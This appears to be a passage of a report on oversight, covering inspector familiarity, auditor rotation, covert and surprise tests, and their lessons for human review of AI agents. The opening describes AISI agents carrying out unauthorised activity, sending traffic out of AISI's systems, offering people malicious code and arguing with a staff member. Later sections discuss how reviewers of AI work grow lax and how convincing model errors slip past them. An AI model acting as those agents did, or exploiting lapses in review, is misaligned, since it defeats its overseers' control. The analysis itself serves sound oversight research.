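AISI says human judgement helped prevent the worst outcomes, but that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases. Its own oversight was slower than Demir's. Nobody was watching the agents in real time. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving its systems. Demir had already challenged the agent by then, since it was still running and able to argue with him.

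AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Nothing in its account suggests that any staff member wanted to object but kept quiet. The lapse looks like outdated trust, which may have been justified when AISI first granted the access. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that it had improved its security and monitoring, and that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

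### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After a pedestrian has died, every unwatched recording looks like a missed chance to save her. Before the crash, a supervisor would have had to pick that operator out of 254 in Tempe, none of whom had yet been in a fatal crash. Hindsight affects interviewees too, and several of the AI users who spoke to Dissanayake and colleagues recognised their lapses only after an output had gone visibly wrong.

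A more serious problem, which also limited the studies of mine explosions, is that investigators seldom examine uneventful cases. Suppose they find lax supervision in 90 percent of accidents. If 90 percent of companies without accidents are equally lax, that finding doesn't help explain what caused the accidents. Supervision might still have been bad everywhere, which would be worth knowing, but accident reports alone can't establish that.

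The Challenger engineers ran into this problem. When they discussed temperature the day before the launch, they looked only at flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage, which had seemed irrelevant, and a pattern appeared. Seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

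The AISI incident is less exposed to this bias, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs rather than only the one that raised the alarm. If someone elsewhere had accepted malicious code from one of its agents, that review would probably have found it. But the agents approached only a handful of people, too few to estimate how often a reviewer would refuse.

Uber could have compared the fatal trip with ordinary ones, which the NTSB could not do. Uber's cameras recorded operators on both, and a random sample of the video would have shown how many were watching the road. The 18 violations Uber did find can't be used to estimate that number, because managers mostly reviewed video after a complaint.

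## Inspection records and the effect of familiar inspectors

Accident investigators mostly see cases that went wrong, but inspection agencies also keep records of ordinary visits. Food-safety agencies, drug regulators and factory auditors return to the same sites for years, sometimes sending the same inspector and sometimes a new one. Researchers have used these records to test whether inspectors find fewer problems at sites they already know.

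### Comparing new and returning inspectors

A drop in violations between visits may only mean that the site has improved. Suppose a restaurant has 20 violations when inspector A first visits, and A finds 60 percent of them, or 12. By the next visit the owner has fixed some and 15 remain. If A now finds only 40 percent, the report lists 6. The drop from 12 to 6 reflects both real improvement and a weaker inspection. If inspector B then visits for the first time and finds 60 percent of the same 15 violations, the report lists 9. Improvement can't explain the rise from 6 to 9, because it would have lowered the count.

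Inspector B might be stricter than inspector A, so researchers compare many inspectors across many sites to estimate how strict each one usually is. They also have to consider how agencies assign inspectors, because an agency that keeps sending the same person to its most troublesome sites would make familiar inspectors look worse than they are.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind measures only what inspectors write down. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites research by Bardach and Kagan that found new government inspectors tend to be more "nit-picking" than experienced ones. A new inspector's longer list could therefore include trivial faults that an experienced inspector sensibly ignores. Ruling this out requires data on a later outcome that the inspector does not control, such as product recalls.

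### Restaurants and supplier factories

The largest effect on violation counts appears in *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), a study of restaurant inspections in Florida. New inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations on their first visit than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in what each inspector tends to cite. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit.

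Short and colleagues found a smaller effect in factories that supply multinational companies. These companies hire auditors to check whether suppliers obey a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire exits. One of the world's largest auditing firms gave the researchers its records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4 percent fewer violations, a reduction of about 0.3 from an average of 6.5 per audit.

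This estimate compares each factory with itself and adjusts for how many times it had already been audited. The adjustment matters because, on average, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. That decline is about nine times the effect of a familiar auditor, so anyone who simply compared early audits with later ones would attribute to familiarity a change that had mostly other causes. Many factories had presumably fixed the problems, and some may have learned to hide them.

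The effect of familiarity could be larger than 4 percent. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar even if only one of its members had visited the factory before, and they could not see visits before 2004, so some of the "new" auditors were probably returning. The auditing firm said it assigned people according to language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which makes it less likely that familiar auditors were sent to unusually good factories. But assignment was not random, and a difference of 4 percent is small enough for a modest bias to matter.

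Familiarity with a site is different from experience in the job. Auditors who had worked at the firm for longer reported more violations, although each further year added less. Training also helped. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Replacing experienced auditors with beginners in response to these results would therefore be a mistake, since the company may only need to send the experienced auditors to different sites.

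### Recalls from medical-device plants

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested whether familiar inspectors were missing important problems. They checked whether the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants predicted later recalls of the plants' products. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*.

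An inspection can end with no action, a request for voluntary action or official action against the plant. Plants that got a clean result had fewer recalls afterwards, as they should if inspections work, but only when the investigator was new to the plant. In one version of the model, in the paper's online appendix, plants with a clean result had a recall rate 27 percent lower than plants facing official action. That difference shrank by about half of its original size with each additional visit by the same investigator, so after two more visits a clean result was almost no guide to the risk of a recall.

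Recalls also became more common as investigators returned to a plant, regardless of the inspection's result. The recall rate was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit, and 57 percent higher after the third, than after the first. The third-visit figure rests on little evidence, because only 171 inspections were third visits. A plausible explanation for the increase is that weaker inspections leave more faults for the plant's customers to discover.

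These results are evidence against the idea that investigators relaxed out of justified trust. If the plants had become more reliable, recalls should have been rarer after repeat visits, but they were more common. The results are also evidence against the objection that newcomers add only trivial findings, since trivial findings would not help predict recalls.

Ball and colleagues found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how often the same investigator returned, which suggests that the FDA was not sending the same investigators back to plants already in trouble. Plants making devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval did see the same investigator more often, but the researchers accounted for that. The pattern also held when they compared each investigator's inspections only with that person's other inspections. Some unmeasured difference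 between plants could still be involved, but all these checks would have to have missed it.

More surprisingly, the appendix shows that the link between repeat visits and recalls depended on whether a different investigator had inspected the plant in between. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and each of these returns was associated with a recall rate about 22 percent higher. In the other 423, a colleague had done the previous inspection, and each return was associated with a recall rate about 40 percent lower. Knowing a plant apparently did no harm if a colleague had inspected it in between. Ball and colleagues therefore propose two policies, rotating investigators and sequencing them. Under sequencing, an investigator could return to a plant after someone else had inspected it, so the agency would keep most of the investigator's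 knowledge of the plant.

### How standards slip between visits

Inspected sites change too. In *Decay, shock, and renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) tracked FDA inspections of drug plants and found a widespread decline in how closely plants followed the routines that protect product quality. An FDA inspection halted the decline. Mergers seemed to make it worse, but being acquired seemed to stop it. In *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people inevitably grow complacent about following steps, and that the buyer in an acquisition is usually a healthier company with better quality controls.

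The finding complicates studies of familiar inspectors. If new inspectors tend to arrive after longer gaps, they will find more violations partly because the plant has had more time to decline. Researchers also measure that decline by what inspectors find, and an inspector who has been away for years may look harder. To separate a plant's decline from a change in scrutiny, researchers would need to compare visits by new and returning inspectors after gaps of equal length.

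The COVID-19 pandemic produced unusually long gaps between inspections. The FDA halted most overseas inspections of drug plants in 2020, and in 2022 it still did 79 percent fewer overseas and 35 percent fewer domestic inspections than in 2019. Citations rose sharply, although every plant had advance notice. A study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy, found that plants complied less well the longer they had gone without a visit, according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in regulation. But the FDA also put far more resources into each inspection, and it may have visited the most worrying plants first. Either would raise citations even if the average plant's compliance had not declined.

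Siemsen concludes that a plant's need for an inspection grows with the time since its last one. He also advises companies to hold mock inspections, even when everything looks fine. The economist Richard Manning, commenting on the study in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), found the decline unsurprising and pointed out that the study could not show how to prevent it. Nelson and Winter would probably have expected the decline too, since the shop clerks they described worked only as hard as the usual supervision required.

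### Inspections late in the day

Long workdays may also lead inspectors to find less. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited about 5 percent fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

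These effects are easy to miss in raw data. In the study's supplement, *How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment*, the simple correlation between violations and time already spent inspecting is practically zero (0.01). The pattern appears only after adjusting for differences between inspectors and between the places they visit. A manager who plotted violations against the time of day would probably conclude that the schedule didn't matter.

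Tiredness passes overnight, while familiarity with a site builds up over repeated visits. If tiredness makes inspectors less strict, they should be strict again at nine the next morning, even at a restaurant they have visited many times. If familiarity is the cause, they should still miss things at that restaurant at nine in the morning, but do better at a new one, even at four in the afternoon. An agency that has the dates and times of its inspections can look for both patterns at once.

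The finishing-time effect may come from wanting to get home rather than from tiredness. Even an inspector who has done only one short inspection that day can want to leave, and citing a violation means explaining it and writing it up. Rest would not remove that motive, but scheduling long or risky inspections first would. For the same reason, a reviewer may read an agent's request to delete a database more carefully at ten in the morning than just before leaving.

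Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a site with poor compliance, even though the next site was unrelated. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a somewhat similar pattern in programmers, who found more hidden defects straight after a visible failure. So an inspector's scrutiny depends on what happened earlier in the day as well as on how well they know the site.

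### Rotating financial auditors

Financial auditing has the longest history of compulsory rotation. A public company pays an outside accounting firm to check its accounts, and a partner at that firm leads the work. Many countries make the firm replace the partner after a fixed number of years, and some make the company change firms. Short and colleagues note that calls for rotation have focused on firms rather than individuals. The idea has also spread beyond accounting. California, for example, makes companies that report greenhouse gas emissions change their outside verifier every six years.

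China requires audit partners to hand over a client after five years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used confidential data for 2006 to 2010 on the corrections that Chinese auditors required before companies published their accounts. This evidence is unusually direct, because outsiders normally can't see what the auditor changed. Auditors required corrections more often in the new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year, when the departing partner knew the client best.

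Results for changing the whole firm are less encouraging. Since 1975, Italy has limited audit firms to nine years with the same client. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new firms spent extra hours on their first audit, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms for several years from 2006, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that this raised audit fees without significantly changing audit quality.

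Opponents of rotation argue that a new auditor who has never seen a company's warehouses, contracts or accounting software may not recognise an odd entry, and will have to rely on the company's staff for explanations. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud in American companies was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and found no sign that it became more likely after a long tenure. But those companies had mostly changed auditors by choice, and a company that is planning a fraud or has quarrelled with its auditor has a reason to change. The Italian evidence is more convincing because the law set the date of the change.

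Partner rotation probably works better than firm rotation because the files stay, along with many of the junior staff who know where things are. Changing the firm loses most of that knowledge. The restaurant results fit the same explanation, since an inspector with a standard list of violations can examine an unfamiliar kitchen fairly well on the first day, while a newcomer to a bank's accounts has much more to learn. Rotation should therefore work better where checking relies less on knowledge of the particular client.

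### Habituation or truce

Either habituation or a truce could explain most of the differences between new and returning inspectors. A returning inspector may have stopped noticing a blocked fire exit, or may notice it and say nothing because the manager has always been pleasant and has promised to clear it, and the report would look the same in both cases. Short and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with bribery, and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish them.

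One piece of evidence favours inattention. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 potential violations. Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, used inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the device led to 11 percent more detected violations. A reminder helps an inspector who forgot to check the refrigerator much more than one who checked it and chose not to report a problem. The increase is close to what Jin and Lee found for a new inspector, so inattention could explain much of the effect of familiarity in Florida. But the device might also have made it harder to excuse not reporting a violation, because an inspector who has just seen the item on a list can't easily claim to have overlooked it.

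The FDA's results also look more like inattention than leniency. An investigator who had come to an understanding with a plant would probably take official action against it less often. In the appendix by Ball and colleagues, familiarity had no detectable effect on the odds of official action, though the estimate is imprecise and the odds could have fallen by as much as 18 percent with each additional visit. But the main change was that a clean result stopped predicting anything, which could happen if investigators kept to their usual standards but looked in the wrong places.

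However, habituation in the strict sense doesn't explain this well. The plants averaged about two inspections each in seven years, and people don't normally stop responding to something they meet once every three years. Short and colleagues suggest instead that returning auditors concentrate on the areas where they found problems before. These auditors may have formed a fixed view of the site, as people in the flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues seem to have done with the automation. Like habituation, a fixed view doesn't require a second party, so it isn't a truce. Rest would not cure it, but a colleague's report might, which could explain why there were fewer recalls when inspectors returned after a colleague's visit.

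The rise in corrections during a Chinese partner's last year is the best evidence for something like a truce. A partner whose attention had faded over four years has no reason to become more observant in the fifth, but does know that a successor will soon go through the same accounts and may ask why the partner accepted certain figures. If knowing this leads to more corrections, the partner could probably have demanded some of them earlier and chose not to. Avoiding disputes had benefited both the partner and the client. However, the partner may only have been protecting a reputation, and no one interviewed these partners about their reasons.

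In the factory audits, who paid had a larger effect than familiarity. Teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. An auditor who wants the next contract risks losing it by being strict, as in a truce, although one who has adopted the payer's interests is closer to capture. Auditing firms also had a reason to send the same people back. Several managers told Short and colleagues that returning auditors worked faster because they knew the building and the staff, which made the audit cheaper. The buyer saves money, the auditor saves time and the factory gets a shorter list of faults, so none of them has much reason to complain. Records of past audits can only suggest that payment caused the difference. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides a stronger test.

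New inspectors could also inherit a truce, as fresh battalions did in the trenches. This did not happen to any great extent in Florida, where newcomers found more violations than their predecessors had. Enemy troops could shell a battalion that broke the truce, but restaurants have no comparable way to punish an inspector. An inspector can also judge a kitchen without asking a predecessor what to ignore.

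### When every reviewer meets the same model

A company can rotate the people who review its AI systems' work. This should weaken any understanding between a reviewer and a particular manager or teammate, and the new reviewer would have no earlier approvals to defend. But a reviewer who changes teams may still be checking the same model's work, unlike a restaurant inspector, who deals with a different kitchen and owner at each new restaurant. If the reviewer's scrutiny fell because they had grown used to the model, changing teams would not fix most of the problem.

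Changing the model as well might not help much. The GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed became more approving of several agents. A reviewer could therefore be just as lenient with a new tool, like an auditor whose visits to one factory made them more lenient at every other.

Rotation also depends on newcomers noticing different things. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, 16 percent of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 40 percent get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can produce errors that look right to most people, and a second reviewer is likely to miss those errors too. A restaurant that learns what its inspector overlooks can exploit only that inspector, but a widely used model with convincing errors presents them to reviewers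 everywhere.

The argument about lost knowledge applies strongly to code. A reviewer who has worked on a payment system for years knows which odd-looking line prevents a double charge, and a newcomer may approve its removal. Code review is closer to auditing a bank than to inspecting a kitchen, so sequencing reviewers looks more promising than permanently replacing them. A team could have a second person review every third or fourth change to the same part of the system, then pass the change and their comments to the reviewer who knows that part best.

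Companies could test these ideas on their own records by borrowing the method of Ball and colleagues. For each approved change, they would note how many of the agent's earlier changes to that project the reviewer had approved, and whether anyone later had to undo the change or repair a fault in it. If careful-looking approvals predict fewer repairs when the reviewer is new to the agent's work, but not when the reviewer is familiar with it, familiarity has made approval less informative. Companies would also need to record which version of the model wrote the code, because a reviewer who has approved the agent's work 50 times may have given some of those approvals to a version that has since been replaced.

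## Randomised trials, covert tests and surprise inspections

To find out whether auditors are more lenient because the factory pays them, researchers need to change who pays at randomly chosen factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and describe the result in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

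### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. A plant that disliked its report could hire someone else the next year, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business.

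The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rotation evidently did not keep auditors honest, probably because the next firm was also paid by the plant.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the audit reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

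This arrangement resembled a truce in some ways. The regulator wanted to know about pollution, but the plants wanted clean reports, and an auditor who told the truth risked losing the client. It was hardly tacit, though, since regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old arrangement. The other half, chosen at random, got four changes:

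- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

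Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old arrangement without warning their auditors, which let the researchers compare reported pollution with an independent measurement. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, while the back-checks placed 19 percent there. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants. Inventing a figure slightly under the limit was cheaper than documenting a very low one and drew no attention.

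Across all pollutants, 56 percent of readings in the back-checks were within the limits, and auditors under the old arrangement reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The four changes cut this excess by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points, but did not eliminate false reports. Auditors under the new arrangement still placed 39 percent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

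By the second year, 15 audit firms were working under both arrangements. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new arrangement. If a firm had grown used to dirty chimneys or did not know how to measure them, it should have made the same mistakes at every plant. A firm might have sent its better teams to the plants where someone could check, but that would also be a response to incentives. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the inspection records that auditors can know how to find a fault and still not report it.

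Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with most of the reduction in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers saw good reasons not to cap them, since those plants had long records of violations.

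Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed a plant's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

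### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes would have left about 30 plants for each. Some changes would also make little sense alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If plants still hired the auditors, the rewards for leniency would weaken the effect of back-checks. And an auditor assigned by the regulator at the old price could not have afforded to take the readings.

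Duflo and colleagues offer two clues from outside the randomised comparison. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began at the new year, with no similar jump elsewhere. Attributing the jump to pay assumes that nothing else changed at that time. Firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement if they had recently had a back-check there, which suggests that the prospect of another one mattered, though the researchers call this result tentative.

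Extra income alone did not make the auditors honest, because firms working under both arrangements could have spent the money on better audits at all their plants but did not.

### Extra inspections that achieved little

The same economists ran a concurrent trial with the regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate of inspections by the regulator's own staff at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

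In the working-paper version of their study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that plants in the extra-inspection group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit. An agency that judged the scheme by inspections and citations would have thought it was working.

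The extra visits probably did little because inspectors already knew where many of the worst plants were. Duflo and colleagues found that when inspectors could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

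Inspectors' judgement was still far from perfect. The regulator had poor information about pollution, and the model implies that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters and inspectors suspect 15 of them. Fifty random visits would find one extreme polluter on average, while 50 visits to the plants they most suspect would find all 15. But repeat visits to those plants would never find the other five, whereas random visits would find one of them about once every 200 visits.

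The trials used random selection for different purposes. The extra inspections used it to search for polluters, which works badly when someone already has a good idea where to look. In the back-checks, it kept auditors from predicting which readings a college would repeat, and that uncertainty deters violations, as in the inspection game. But deterrence also needs a penalty, and a random visit to an ordinary plant usually turned up nothing that the regulator would punish severely.

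An organisation with limited time therefore has a reason to let its experts choose most of the cases for close inspection, and to pick at random when it checks the experts. Inspecting a few cases at random is still worthwhile because it can reveal problems the experts don't suspect.

### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In early 2015, undercover auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security carried weapons and fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that the figure was never meant to be public but leaked to ABC News. Most American screeners work for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the same department.

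In 2013, the TSA's head described covert testers to Congress as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, according to Good Morning America. That excuse was not available in 2015, when the department's inspector general testified that the testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training and that the results were consistent across all eight airports (Roth 2015, *TSA*).

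The tests measured the whole checkpoint, so the 96 percent failure rate doesn't show how closely screeners were looking. Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error. If a scanner doesn't display a hidden object, a screener will miss it however carefully they study the screen. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, by contrast, anyone who read the command could see the danger. The detailed airport results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 67 failures came from poor scrutiny.

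Results from later rounds are less complete. Auditors tested 20 airports for a report in September 2017. An ABC source put the failure rate at around 80 percent, according to Fortune (2017), while CBS put it above 70 percent, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *DHS Investigation*. Either rate would be an improvement on 2015, but neither is official, and the testers may have carried different objects. Roth's office found no improvement in checked baggage screening between 2009 and 2014, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in the meantime. The office still reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, procedures and equipment in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022).

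The TSA also runs its own covert tests, which local staff at each airport carried out for years. In 2015, the agency hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Local staff had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise, and some airports used new hires, members of the National Guard or FBI personnel.

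A screener who recognises a tester can pass without colluding with anyone. Zenko adds that testers who want the screeners to do well may unconsciously give themselves away. Occasionally the help was more deliberate. According to Defense Daily, when inspectors were testing access to secure areas, TSA officials emailed airports details of the testers' methods, including their fake IDs, and a description of one tester.

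An agency's own examiners can be stricter than outsiders. In 2010, the TSA replaced an outside contractor with its own examiners for the annual skills exam that screeners must pass to keep their jobs. Pass rates fell, and officials told GAO that the new examiners were less flexible in their scoring. Hiring a contractor helped with the covert tests partly because strangers are harder to recognise, which matters much less in an exam that everybody knows is happening.

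Covert tests did not reliably lead to repairs either. GAO found that the TSA neither required local security directors to follow the recommendations from its tests nor tracked whether they had. A 2019 follow-up, also titled *Aviation Security*, found that the agency had set no deadlines for dealing with the weaknesses. The process it created in 2015 to resolve them had not yet resolved any, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA’s Covert Testing Efforts*. Bumgardner (2019) told Congress in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations* that seven of the eight recommendations from the 2017 tests were still open as of June 2019.

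The latest dispute is over the department's decision in July 2025 to let all passengers keep their shoes on during screening. A classified report that November found that many body scanners could not properly check footwear, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Noem, then the department's head, testified that it had carried out all of the report's recommendations, but a memo from the inspector general undercut her account, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. A covert test can reveal a fault that officials have a reason to leave alone because the policy is popular.

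Zenko argues that running a test and ignoring the result can be far worse than running none. That goes too far if the result eventually reaches someone who will act on it, as happened when the 2015 leak prompted retraining and new procedures. But repeated failures without consequences could teach staff that failing is safe.

It is hard to say whether a truce kept standards low, because a covert tester sees only that the bag went through, not why. Roth described a culture that resisted oversight, and he hoped staff would become able to raise risks "without fear of retribution", which suggests that some had been afraid to. Bumgardner blamed the human failures on complacency or a lack of critical thinking, neither of which requires an understanding with anyone else.

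### False weapons in X-ray images

A screener may work for a long time without meeting a covert tester. Threat image projection tests screeners much more often by inserting a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who flags the picture learns at once that it was false, and one who misses it is notified of the miss. The system records screeners' scores, and TSA policy requires extra training for anyone who scores below a target.

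The idea of planting false targets is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspection. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that screeners face an extreme version of the rare-target effect, and adding fake ones makes targets more common.

There is little direct evidence that this keeps screeners alert. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study of airport screeners that used projection data and found that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Such data exist only where the system is running, so the false weapons did not prevent the decline, though it might have been steeper without them. Becker and colleagues found only a narrow benefit from planted targets, which is a further reason for caution because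 an airport can plant only the weapons in its image library.

Scores can also rise without screeners getting better at finding real weapons, because some projected images look artificial and screeners may learn to spot them. The TSA replaces images that nearly everyone catches and reviews those that many people miss. This keeps the test from becoming too easy but doesn't show whether the skill carries over to real weapons.

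The TSA could have measured the effect of projection between 2009 and 2012, when software problems led it to switch the system off for long periods on some new X-ray machines. It could have compared covert test results at airports with and without projection, allowing for the difference in machines. But nearly 14 percent of airports reported no projection scores at all in 2013, and the agency's own covert test results were unreliable. Projection had been in use at many checkpoints for years when the auditors got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Their success doesn't prove projection useless, since it tests only whether a screener notices an object in an X-ray image.

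### Unannounced drug inspections in India

The FDA usually gave foreign drug plants notice of inspections, often weeks ahead. Plants could use the time to clean up and to complete or alter their records. In January 2014, the FDA's office in India began a pilot in which inspectors arrived unannounced or at short notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60 percent. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015.

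The increase is large, but the FDA did not randomly choose which plants to inspect without notice, so the comparison is between inspections before and during the pilot. By the time of the pilot, the agency had become much more suspicious of Indian manufacturers. In 2013, a subsidiary of Ranbaxy, one of the largest, had pleaded guilty in the United States to selling adulterated drugs.

If inspectors also began visiting more of the plants they suspected, serious findings would have risen even with advance notice. Suppose inspectors make serious findings at 10 percent of ordinary plants and 30 percent of suspect ones. If suspect plants go from a quarter of inspections to half, the overall rate rises from 15 to 20 percent, an increase of a third. Inspectors on a new programme may also have searched harder. To isolate the effect of notice, the FDA could randomly choose which plants due for inspection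 to warn, and send the same inspectors to both groups.

Surprise is still a plausible cause. Even in the Gujarat audit trial, auditors agreed the dates of their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. Workers at Gouldner's gypsum plant similarly faked compliance when the safety inspector came. Unannounced visits mainly prevent this kind of staging, and do much less about an inspector who would rather not look for problems.

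### Incentives, attention and how long the effects lasted

The Gujarat audit trial is the clearest case of a change in incentives. The audit firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they measured it more honestly once the plant could no longer dismiss them and a college might repeat the reading. The results of these back-checks were hard to fake, as were those of the raids that broke the trench truces.

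Threat image projection mainly affects screeners' attention. It shows them what to look for and reports each miss, but holding up a queue to search a bag remains just as awkward. Covert tests mostly measured performance. They could also have changed incentives, but only if someone had been held accountable for the results.

None of these studies followed the effects for long. In Gujarat, the lower emissions lasted at least until the survey about six months after the final audits. It is less certain that the auditors would have stayed honest. The pollution they reported under the new arrangement fell during the first year, then jumped when pay for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues attribute the fall to plants becoming cleaner. The jump suggests that auditors had still been under-reporting some pollution, and they may have been starting to return to their earlier habits.

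At the US airports, the gap between local and contractor test results narrowed within about six months, after headquarters told local directors what the contractor had found. GAO's account does not cover later results. The FDA's pilot lasted about a year and a half, too short to show whether plants had improved or just learned to be ready at any time.

Back-checkers can also develop truces with the people they check. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors, which a two-year trial was unlikely to reveal. The colleges dealt with the same audit firms season after season, just as the auditors had dealt with the same plants. Sending a second college to repeat a few of the first one's readings would have been a cheap way to check for collusion.

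## Ways to detect and break a truce in AI oversight

A company could use back-checks and surprise tests on the people who review its AI, but first it would want to know whether they had stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues list warning signs and remedies. They drew much of the list from research on earlier kinds of automation and present it as proposals, not test results.

### Signs in activity records

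Review time is the easiest sign to collect. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. If a reviewer used to spend ten minutes on a change and now spends five, they may have stopped reading closely. They may also have learned where this agent tends to go wrong and look there first, or the agent may now supply test results that the reviewer used to produce. Review time could also stay flat on complex work if the reviewer had good evidence that the agent handled it as reliably as simple work.

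The disagreement rate has the same weakness, because a reviewer who objects less often may have less to object to. A fall in objections to complex work is more suspicious, since such work usually contains more faults, but the company may have started giving that work to a better model.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. They reason that someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But a careful reviewer would also stop asking if the agent's reports had started to include that information.

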